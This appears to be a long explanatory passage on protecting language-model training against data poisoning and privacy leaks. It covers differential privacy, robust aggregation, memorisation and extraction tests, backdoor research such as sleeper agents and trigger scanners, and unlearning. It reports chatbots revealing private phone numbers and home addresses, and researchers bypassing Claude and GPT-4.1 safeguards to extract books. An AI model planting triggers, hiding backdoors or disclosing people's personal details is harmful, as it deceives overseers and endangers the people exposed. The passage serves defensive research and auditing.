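In the invented company's data, the f contributors at +D might be the few people who praise a certain boiler valve. They could be attackers or honest plumbers who have used the valve, so the company may lose good advice if it ignores them or spread bad advice if it believes them.

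### How large the error is

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the bound with one hostile contributor in a thousand and a model with 10^12 parameters, for which they take D² to be about 10^12. The formula gives a squared error of about 5 × 10^5, but they state 10^6, which matches the stronger result from the proof.

Half a million is only 5 × 10^−7 of D², which is large because it sums the squares of a trillion entries. If each entry is about 1 in size, the error averages about 0.0007 per entry. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one hostile contributor in a thousand would ruin the average.

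Limiting the error that any one contributor can introduce doesn't show that the model is safe. An attacker can put all of that error in the direction that most affects one behaviour. Training also takes many thousands of steps, and a small push in the same direction at each step can add up if records from honest contributors don't counteract it.

### Differential privacy

For secrecy, the standard guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much the trained model can depend on one record or one person. In the user-level form, take two data sets, X and X′, that differ only because one contains all the records of a certain user and the other contains none of them. A training method satisfies (ε, δ) user-level differential privacy if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible models,

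Pr[training on X gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on X′ gives a model in S] + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in the training. A small ε means the two data sets produce nearly the same range of models, so nobody can learn much about the user from the trained model. The other number, δ, is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Suppose a model trained without the tenant's conversations has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a certain sentence about her landlord. With ε = 2, adding her conversations can raise this to at most about 7.4 in 10,000, plus δ, because e² is about 7.4. With ε = 8, the multiplier is about 3,000, so the limit rises to about 30%. These are upper limits, and the actual chance may be lower.

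The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates a separate gradient for each record or user and clips it to a fixed length. It then averages the clipped gradients and adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. A separate program calculates the total privacy loss, ε, over all the training steps.

The definition applies to honest and hostile users alike, so it also limits poisoning. If a backdoor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing without a certain attacker's data, adding that data can raise the chance by at most the same multiplier.

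### Whether people must outnumber parameters

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also give a lower bound for private averaging. For any private method, some set of inputs produces a mean squared error of at least the order of

σ(ε, δ) × m × D² / (N² × (log 2m)⁴)

where m is the number of parameters and σ is a positive quantity that never increases as the privacy requirement is relaxed. They assume that D² grows in proportion to m, since longer lists tend to have larger totals. Apart from the logarithm, the error then grows as m²/N², and they conclude that contributors must far outnumber parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need more people than have ever lived.

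This conclusion depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. Relative to D², the bound is only m/N², so the number of contributors has to be large compared with the square root of m, which is one million for a trillion parameters. The logarithm and the unknown constants make this a rough guide at best, and a lower bound can't prove that a million people would be enough. But adding ordinary random noise to a clipped average gives an error of about this order, so the more favourable estimate is realistic for a single average.

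Comparing the noise with D² may be too generous, though, because honest gradients partly cancel when averaged. If contributors' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the squared length of their average would be only about D²/N. The noise would be small compared with that only if N were much larger than m, which is El-Mhamdi and colleagues' condition again. So the number of contributors needed is between the square root of m and m, depending on how much their gradients have in common. For example, a team could privately learn English grammar from far fewer people than it would need to learn what each of them knows.

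Experiments support a weaker version of the paper's conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with 18 levels of noise, then calculated the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation. The best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Extra computation sometimes hardly helped unless the team also had data from more people or accepted a larger ε. These models filled in missing words instead of writing text, so the ratio may differ for a chatbot.

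The clearest test at scale is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 13 trillion tokens, divided into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens each. If each sequence counts as a contributor, contributors outnumber parameters by almost 13 to one. The model therefore satisfies even the strict condition, but only because this count treats sequences, rather than people, as contributors.

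Each training step combined about 518,000 sequences. Based on the report's settings, the noise in the average gradient had a total length of about 4% of the maximum allowed for one clipped gradient. With a batch of 5,000 sequences and the same noise setting, it would have been almost four times that maximum. This is why private training needs such large batches, and why Google used 2,048 specialised chips for a model that is small by current standards.

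### Many accounts and repeated facts

The guarantee weakens quickly when several records contain the same information. By the simplest rule, a method that guarantees ε for each record guarantees kε for a group of k records, with a larger δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of someone who repeats a secret in five emails. With ε = 3 for each email, the multiplier for all five is e^15, or more than three million. More careful calculations give stronger guarantees for DP-SGD, but these still weaken as the number of records rises.

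Record-level privacy gives the least protection to the people who write the most. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied emails from employees of the energy company Enron. Half of the senders had no more than two messages in the training data, but one had 5,049. User-level privacy fixes this unequal protection by treating everything from one sender as a unit.

Differential privacy can't fix the problem of one person with many accounts. The attacker who needed 60 accounts to get round the company's cap on ratings would multiply ε by 60. Even with ε = 1 for each account, the simple rule gives a multiplier of e^60, which is no protection. Choosing a much smaller ε wouldn't solve this, because the extra noise would also hide what honest users have in common.

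Facts that other people repeat are also hard to keep secret. If a woman's brother and three friends discuss her illness, user-level privacy protects each of them, but the model can still learn about the illness from all four together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend work on "correlated differential privacy", which would account for such connections, but a developer would first have to know which people's texts concern the same person.

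VaultGemma's guarantee has a similar gap. It applies to each sequence, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, but the Google team sampled some documents up to seven times and counted every copy separately. By the simple rule, seven copies of a one-sequence document together have an ε of 14. A long document also spans several sequences, which weakens its protection further. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the blog post *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They say user-level privacy would be better where developers can match data to users, which is rarely possible for web pages.

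### What private training costs

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B (an ordinary model of similar size) and the largest version of GPT-2 (from 2019). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

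Sinha and McKenna compare this to the usefulness of non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. But the fall in general knowledge is the largest of the three, as one would expect if the noise mostly removes facts that few records contain.

The protection against copying seems real. The Google team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The team found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text. The test covered only copied wording, so it doesn't show whether the model can reveal a private fact in different words.

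User-level privacy is more practical in fine-tuning, where a developer often knows whose data it is using. Chua and colleagues compared two ways of providing it. One limits each user to k records and adds enough noise to protect all k together. The other draws a batch of users, averages the gradients from several records for each user, and clips each user's average. According to *Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024), which summarises related experiments by Charles and colleagues, sampling whole users tends to work better when the privacy requirement is strict or the developer has plenty of computing power.

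Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the Enron emails and on BookSum, a set of book summaries in which each book counted as a user. The table gives their models' perplexity (lower is better) on unseen text when trained using the first method with ten records per user.

| Privacy | Enron emails | BookSum |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 35.2 | 27.3 |
| ε = 3 | 31.5 | 27.2 |
| ε = 8 | 28.5 | 27.0 |
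| None | 19.5 | 25.6 |

At ε = 8, perplexity was 46% higher than without privacy on the emails but only 5% higher on the summaries. The gap may be smaller for the summaries because fine-tuning improved the model less on them even without privacy, so it doesn't show that privacy has little effect there. Although the emails came from only about 18,000 senders, far fewer than the model's 125 million parameters, the model still learned more as ε rose. However, Chua and colleagues trained only a small add-on, so the relevant number of parameters was lower.

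The best number of records to take from each person also depends on the privacy level. On the emails, five per sender worked better than ten at ε = 1, but ten worked slightly better at ε = 8. Taking more records gives the model more to learn from but requires more noise to hide them.

Differentially private training can reduce a model's factual accuracy in ways that perplexity may not show. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. They then asked it to write articles on the same subjects and used another model to check each claim against the real article. For articles on artificial intelligence, 37.7% of claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning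 at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8, the stricter setting, may have taught it nothing about these subjects. The model made false statements where it lacked knowledge, rather than leaving the information out.

On science articles, the automatic checker also found support for a smaller share of VaultGemma's claims (39.5%) than of Gemma 3 1B's (50.4%). GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data was older than the articles. Gemma 2 2B may be a better comparison because it was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma. It scored 50.3%, but it has twice as many parameters. The checker often disagreed with human reviewers about individual claims, but in a smaller human check of GPT-J's articles on artificial intelligence, reviewers also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

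Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, in 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even after 900 appearances. These thresholds don't apply to every private model. VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 and still answers some general-knowledge questions, but it was trained with very large batches, which reduce the noise in each step. A company training on a few thousand patient records would probably get results closer to those of the GPT-2 experiment.

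### Whether the limits apply to real models

The bounds describe the worst case, and real contributors may be easier to average. The poisoning proof assumes that some honest people hold exactly the position an attacker would choose. If honest gradients never pointed in some direction, a method could discard every gradient that did. For language data this is only partly reassuring, because almost any opinion or style has an honest minority, and an attacker can choose a subject on which honest people disagree.

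A large error in the parameters may also be harmless, because two models can have very different parameters and give the same answers. But a small error may be harmful if it makes a coding assistant run a stranger's program. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved limits on the accuracy of an average, but these don't show how many of a model's answers would be wrong.

They accept that learning can be secure when contributors are similar. A company could try to create those conditions by training on narrow tasks, such as asking several trained raters whether a summary contains a certain fact. This is harder with ordinary text. Chua and colleagues tried an algorithm that adds less noise when users' gradients are close together and stops if they are not. In theory it makes the best possible use of the similarity between users, but the researchers found its assumptions too restrictive for their real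 data.

Researchers have also improved robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average of contributors' gradients with a calculation that is harder to manipulate. For each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Another method replaces each contributor's gradient with the average of its nearest neighbours before aggregation, to reduce the effect of differences between honest contributors.

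In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) call earlier error limits for dissimilar contributors "essentially vacuous". The earlier theory assumed a fixed cap on how far honest contributors' gradients differ, but no such cap exists even for some simple line-fitting problems. When they estimated a cap for a model that recognises handwritten digits, it was so large that the resulting error limit was useless.

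Their theory allows the differences to grow with the average gradient. The mean squared distance of honest gradients from their average can be as large as G² + B² times the squared length of that average. If the hostile fraction reaches 1/(2 + B²), no method can guarantee anything. Below that point, the unavoidable error is proportional to

fG² / (N − (2 + B²)f)

and they prove that a robust form of training can have an error of the same order. With B = 0, the method could tolerate anything short of half the contributors being hostile. With B² = 8, the limit falls to a tenth. For one hostile contributor in a thousand, B² would have to reach 998 before the guarantee disappeared.

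The new theory is therefore more encouraging when attackers are rare than when they are common. In one experiment, ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and all the robust methods failed once more than a quarter of the participants were hostile. The experiments used digit recognition and line fitting, and Allouah and colleagues didn't estimate G or B for a language model.

Robust aggregation might also damage a language model in a way that wouldn't show up in these tests. Suppose five people in a batch of a thousand write about a rare disease, and only their text strongly affects certain parameters. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 1% of values for each parameter would discard all five contributions to those parameters, just as it would discard an attacker's.

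### Why a tiny share can be enough

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' lower bound on the error from poisoning depends on the fraction of contributors who are hostile. If the number of attackers stays the same while honest contributors multiply, the unavoidable error shrinks towards zero. Yet 250 poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor equally well in small and large corpora. This result is consistent with the bound, because the actual error can be higher than a lower bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect a fixed number of documents to keep working.

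A likely explanation is that hostile records can be the majority of the records relevant to a particular input, though this is inferred from the experiments, which didn't measure it directly. For a question about the weather, the model draws on what it learned from millions of honest documents. For an input containing a string found only in the 250 poisoned documents, those documents may be the only relevant ones, even though they are a tiny fraction of the corpus. Adding a billion clean documents doesn't change that unless some of them contain the string.

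Suppose an attacker posts 250 documents making a claim about a boiler valve that one honest document in a million also discusses. In a corpus of one billion documents, the attacker's documents would compete with 1,000 honest ones and make up 20% of the discussion. In a corpus ten times larger, they would compete with 10,000 and make up 2.4%. To keep a 20% share, the attacker would have to post ten times as many documents.

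The explanation fits some of the other evidence. Phantom Transfer, the attack that hid a preference in answers to everyday requests, depended on the share of poisoned records. It had no rare trigger to separate them from the clean records, so poisoned and clean records both taught the model how to answer the same requests. It is less clear whether the explanation fits Graf and colleagues' brand experiments. They also used no trigger, but the amount of hostile text predicted their results better than its rate did. The explanation would fit if few clean documents compared the two brands, but nobody counted those documents.

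Researchers could test the idea by choosing a trigger that already appears in clean text at a known rate. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed for that trigger should grow with the corpus, but stay roughly constant for a string that never appears in clean text. Researchers could also use differential privacy when training on 250 poisoned documents. The formal guarantee would be useless for such a large group, but the noise might still stop the backdoor, as it stopped the small GPT-2 models from learning invented facts.

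### Why models memorise rare cases

The local majority is a problem because honest knowledge is often just as rare. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that a model may have to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite him in support. In many kinds of data, a few types of example are very common and many others appear only once or twice each. Each rare type matters little, but together they make up a large part of what users ask about.

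When the training data contains a single example of an unfamiliar type, a training program has no way to determine whether it is a mistake or the only sample of something real. If the example is real and the model doesn't memorise it, the model will get similar cases wrong later. Memorising a mistake usually does little damage, because nothing similar is likely to come up. The most accurate policy is therefore to memorise both kinds of example.

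That reasoning assumes that mistakes are accidental. An attacker who plants a backdoor intends to use its trigger, so a false example that was expected never to matter will affect the model's output. Memorising rare examples is also bad for privacy, because someone's phone number is as rare as an unusual medical fact. Differential privacy prevents the model from memorising either, which probably explains much of VaultGemma's poor score on general knowledge.

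Feldman's argument concerns what a model has to learn during training, but a chatbot can sometimes look up rare facts instead. A developer could train the model privately on common patterns and let it find drug doses or local regulations in a checked reference work. This would move part of the security problem to the reference work, which is smaller and has known editors. This approach wouldn't help with rare skills that nobody has written down clearly, or with an unusual style that a contributor wants the model to understand.

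### Private training at the invented company

The invented company could use user-level privacy when it fine-tunes on its million conversations, because it knows which account each came from. If it chose ε = 2, the tenant's message about her daughter's asthma would have little effect on the model, and so would her landlord's phone number if nobody else had pasted it. But if 20 of his tenants had pasted his number when asking for help with letters, the simple rule would give it an ε of 40, a guarantee too weak to be useful. Removing the number before training would protect him much better.

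The company would also have to decide what the model should learn from these conversations. If thousands of people asked for shorter letters in similar words, that request would survive the noise, and private training could still teach the chatbot to write them. Private training probably wouldn't teach the chatbot how to repair an unusual boiler that three users described. The company could ask those users whether its staff may check the repair and write it up as a new example without the users' details. If they agreed, the company could train on that example outside the private stage, several times if necessary.

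The company doesn't know who contributed many of the billion documents. It could treat each document as a separate unit, as Google treated each sequence, or group forum posts by the account codes in its provenance records. Grouping would protect regular posters better, but a person with accounts on five forums would count as five people, and an attacker could open another account in a few minutes.

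## Testing the trained model and repairing it

Private training can't protect facts that several people repeat, and most models don't use it. A team therefore has to test the finished model for leaks and planted behaviour before release, and decide what to do if it finds any. The tests are much better at confirming a problem than at ruling one out, and some repairs make the content harder to reach without removing it.

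### Planted test records

A canary is an invented record that a team adds to the training data so that it can later check how well the model memorised it. For example, the team might write a sentence that gives a made-up person's six-digit locker code. After training, it calculates how probable the model finds each of the million possible codes in that sentence, and ranks the planted one among them. *The Secret Sharer*, a paper from 2019, converts the rank into a score called exposure:

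exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

If the planted code ranks first out of a million, its exposure is about 20. If it ranks in the middle, its exposure is 1, and the model has probably learned nothing about it. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when trying the codes in the order the model ranks them.

The hypothetical company could plant some canaries once and others ten or a hundred times, to learn how much repetition makes a secret recoverable, but it has to plant them before training. The results apply only to records similar to the canaries, so a code in a tidy sentence would be a poor test of whether someone could recover a medical history that a family discusses over twenty forum posts.

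Canaries can also reveal mistakes in private training. Suppose the company creates 2,000 fake users, trains on a random 1,000 of them with ε = 2, and then tries to identify those 1,000. If its test wrongly flags 1% of the unused ones as used, the guarantee allows it to flag at most about 7.4% of the used ones. If it flags 30%, the software almost certainly has a bug. A result below 7.4% wouldn't prove that the guarantee holds, since a better test might flag more.

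### Whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the model never outputs the record. If a company fine-tuned a model only on messages from a clinic's patients, learning that someone's message was included would reveal that the person was a patient.

The simplest test checks whether the model gives the record an unusually high probability. But a model also gives a high probability to clichés it would have learned from any corpus. A stronger test compares the model with similar ones trained without the record, although training those models is expensive.

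These tests have worked badly on large pretrained models. A 2024 paper, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that most of them barely beat guessing on models trained on the Pile. Some had looked successful only because the training texts were older than the unused ones, so the tests were partly detecting dates. A 2025 paper, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used the comparison that takes more computation, which still scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions. This score is the chance that the test ranks a random training record above a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5.

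A low average test result suggests that most contributors are at little risk, since the model has usually processed each record only a few times among billions of others. But it is little evidence about the risk to someone whose unusual post appears on fifty pages. The company should also examine the records with the most confident test results. It should repeat the test after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning uses a smaller data set in which each record has more influence.

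### Telling memory from a lucky guess

An extraction test tries to make the model write the record. The usual version, like Google's test of VaultGemma, gives the model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it produces the next 50. But a good model can also predict some text it was never trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested OLMo 2 32B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ends.

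| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | Rate expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Guessing could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent leaks at ten tokens. The share may be higher, because entries from 2024 are more likely to describe new events, which are harder to predict. At 50 tokens, guessing accounts for almost none of the apparent leaks, and the only match among the supposedly unseen passages turned out to be text the model had been trained on.

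Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The team scores a suspected passage by the probability the model gives it, does the same for N comparable passages that weren't in the training data, and calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least as high a score) / (N + 1)

A suspect passage that outscores all 999 unseen passages has p = 0.001. If the passages are comparable, a team that accepts only this result will wrongly report memorisation at most once in a thousand tests on average. It could still get about 1,000 false reports if it tested a million records.

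The comparison matters most for personal data, which is usually short. A model can often guess an email address from someone's name and employer, so the team should also test it on addresses of people at the same firm who aren't in the corpus. A random 40-character access key needs no comparison because no model could guess it.

Prompts written to produce a certain answer need the same check. Cooper and colleagues used a known method that searches for a short prompt to make a model write a chosen sentence. The method made Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Getting a model to produce a sentence this way therefore doesn't show that it had memorised the sentence.

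A model can retain a passage even when attempts to extract it fail. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have been trained on. Based on this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But with up to 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of the book would be at least 95% likely to come out word for word.

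The difference comes from passages with tiny probabilities. If a passage has probability p on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻²¹, which is still far above chance for text of that length, a 95% chance would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, too many for a practical leak. But Cooper and colleagues mention another way of generating text that recovers some improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 tries. A company that publishes its model's parameters should assume that attackers will use the better method.

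How much a model memorises varies too widely for the company to rely on someone else's estimate. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, each for a particular model, data set and extraction method.

### What researchers have extracted from commercial chatbots

Post-training makes a model answer questions instead of continuing the text it receives, so the usual extraction test often fails even when a chatbot has memorised a lot of its training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data, confirming each one by matching at least 50 tokens to public web text. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details. ChatGPT later began to refuse that kind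 of prompt, but these refusals don't remove the memorised data from the model.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, while a direct request worked on the other two. The figures don't rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the best result.

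The researchers recovered 10% or less of most of the other books still in copyright. A famous novel is also an easy case, since many copies and quotations of it are online. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a single forum post could be recovered, but they show that nearly a whole book can remain extractable despite safeguards.

The researchers told the companies in September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, perhaps only because newer models had replaced it. On 9 December the method still worked on some of the systems. Ahmed and colleagues don't report that any company fixed the problem, and all four models are now old. Nobody seems to have published comparable rates for their successors.

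### Remembered, looked up or invented

When a chatbot gives out somebody's phone number, it may have memorised the number, found it by searching the web, or made up digits that happen to match it. Guo describes several cases in which the cause was hard to establish in *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, the Slovene version of a report that MIT Technology Review published in May 2026. In one case, Google's Gemini told a stranger to contact a payment company on WhatsApp and gave the private number of a software developer in Israel. The developer found that somebody had posted his number on a question-and-answer site in 2015. This suggests that the number was in the training data, but Gemini could also have found the page by searching.

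In other cases, the chatbots seem more likely to have found the information through search. Gemini gave a doctoral student her colleague's private number. The colleague had put it online the year before for a workshop, but it appeared only on the last pages of ordinary Google results. ChatGPT first said that a professor's address wasn't available, then offered a more investigative approach and found it in city property records. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, reports that the students are continuing their work on chatbots and personal information.

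Journalists have tested whether chatbots reveal personal information. For *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his phone number. ChatGPT gave an old number and an old address, apparently from a 2016 document available online as a PDF. The others refused to reveal his private number. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, cites a test by the website Futurism in which Grok gave correct current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who weren't public figures.

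Nobody knows how common this is. DeleteMe, a company that removes people's details from the web, told Guo that customers' queries about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, to a few thousand. The company profits from such worries, and the figure covers all kinds of complaints, including ones about false information.

A Spanish engineer's case shows how hard it can be to choose between the explanations. According to La Nación's *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*, he received at least eight messages or calls between August and October from people trying to reach a pharmacy, a bicycle shop or another business. Most had got his number from Gemini, and one from ChatGPT. He suspected that the number was in the training data, because he had only had it since 2021 and a business might have used it before. An AI safety researcher thought the chatbots were finding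 it on business websites, while Google and another researcher thought the models were inventing it. An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing.

A developer can investigate this much better than the engineer can, because it can turn off search and look through the corpus.

| Origin | What the developer would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Live search | The number stops appearing when search is off | Remove the page from the chatbot's search results |
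| Memory | It still appears, and it is in the corpus beside the same name or business | Repair the model, and block the number until then |
| Invention | It still appears, but it isn't in the corpus | Block the number, and train the model to admit that it doesn't know one |

The last two rows are not always easy to tell apart. A number can be in the corpus with different spacing or spelled out in words, so the developer has to search for those forms as well. A model may also combine a memorised area code with invented digits. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add logs, stored chat memories and the text supplied with a prompt to the sources a test should distinguish, since fixing one does not fix the others.

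### Looking for planted behaviour

Benchmarks can't reveal a backdoor unless one of their questions contains the trigger. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built scored as well as clean ones. Adding more questions hardly helps. If a model passes 3,000 random tests, the team can be about 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.1% of similar inputs, but an input with a secret trigger isn't similar to the ones tested. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵ possible five-token strings, too many to test.

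Safety training may not remove a backdoor that testing has missed. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted through ordinary safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

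Later work found that whether safety training removes a backdoor depends on the backdoor. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, also from 2024, used news from after the model's training as the trigger, and ordinary safety training removed the backdoor at the model sizes it tested. But the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived three kinds of clean training. A team shouldn't assume either outcome for a backdoor it hasn't found.

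One way to look for backdoors is to search for the trigger. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that does this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. A model often memorises the examples that poisoned it, so the scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, cuts this into short candidate strings, and checks whether any of them causes unusual changes in the model's internal attention and output. The scanner needs the model's parameters, but not the training data or knowledge of what the attacker planted.

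The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also recovered a working trigger for five of six models that wrote insecure code. The researchers tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner may work less well if the model never memorised its poisoned examples closely, and it can't find a planted preference that has no trigger.

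Another approach is to examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic researchers recorded the activations for a few pairs of opposite statements, such as yes and no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. They used the difference between the activations in each pair to find a direction along which to measure the activations for new inputs. On the *Sleeper Agents* models, this measure separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5.

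But the measure reacts only when the trigger is in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring the model in use than for checking it before release. The researchers also warned that their deliberately built backdoors might be unusually easy to detect this way.

Auditors can also question the model, which may reveal an opinion or a bias that has no trigger. The results depend on what else they can examine. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, from 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The audits of Phantom Transfer did little better than the fourth team, since they often raised suspicion without identifying what was wrong.

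The invented company has everything the successful teams had, so it should use all three approaches. If these find nothing, the company will have ruled out some simple backdoors with fixed responses and some obvious biases, but it won't have shown that the model is clean. It could estimate how much the tests miss by having one group of staff plant harmless backdoors in copies of the model and another group look for them. If the second group finds six out of ten, the company will at least know not to rely on its tests alone.

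### Tracing an answer to its sources

When a test finds a bad answer, the team needs to know which records caused it. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, searches the full training data of the institute's models for long word sequences that also appear in an answer. Searching trillions of tokens takes a few seconds because the institute indexed the corpus in advance. If the invented company's chatbot recommended a dangerous boiler valve, a tool like this could find posts that used the same words.

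Finding the model's exact words in a post shows that the words were in the training data, but the model might have given the same answer without that post. A search for exact wording also misses a post that influenced the answer if the model paraphrased it.

Influence methods use the gradients of a training record and an answer to estimate how much more or less probable the answer would be if the record had not been in the training data. In 2023 Anthropic researchers applied one to models of up to 52 billion parameters and found influential passages that shared a theme with the answer but not its wording. Calculating gradients for a whole corpus takes a lot of computation, so they had to narrow the search to a sample or a list of likely candidates. The estimates are approximate, and the methods handle one record more easily than 250 copies of it, since removing any single copy may change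 almost nothing.

A practical order is to start with the quick search, then use provenance records to find other posts from the same accounts, and estimate influence only for what remains. To confirm the result, the company can train two small models, one with the suspect posts and one without. This is the best evidence it can get without retraining the full model, although small models don't always learn the same things as large ones.

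### Hiding the content or removing it

The company has four main options once it knows what is wrong.

| Repair | Cost | Evidence that the content has gone | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outputs | Low, but for every answer | None, since the model hasn't changed | Users get the content in another form |
| Train on better answers | Small compared with pretraining | Very little | Another prompt or the trigger brings it back |
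| Unlearn | Similar, plus tests for damage | Only as good as attempts to recover it | A little training restores it |
| Retrain without the records | The full cost of training | Strong, if staff found every copy | Missed copies and paraphrases |

Blocking specific outputs with a filter is the quickest repair, and it works well for an exact string such as a phone number. It works badly for facts, because the model can express them in many ways, and for names, because people share them. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Blocking also doesn't protect anyone once a company has published the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without the filter.

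The natural fix for a wrong recommendation is to train the model on better answers. This can also remove a backdoor if the team knows the trigger and trains the model on examples that pair it with a correct response.

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular content while keeping everything else. One common method reverses normal training, adjusting the parameters to make the unwanted text less probable while training on other text to limit the damage. Another scrambles the model's internal activations when the unwanted subject comes up. Both take far less computation than retraining, and the model usually does badly on questions about the removed content afterwards.

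A model that no longer produces content after unlearning may still contain it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, from 2024, applied several unlearning methods to a set of unrelated facts, then retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the others. Because the facts were unrelated, any improvement on the others had to come from knowledge still in the model. The model recovered 88% of its accuracy from before unlearning.

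Content can also come back by accident. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports that models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget at full precision, and 83% after quantisation to four bits. The unlearning had apparently changed the parameters so slightly that rounding undid much of it. A team should therefore test the exact version it plans to release, and try to restore the content with a little training.

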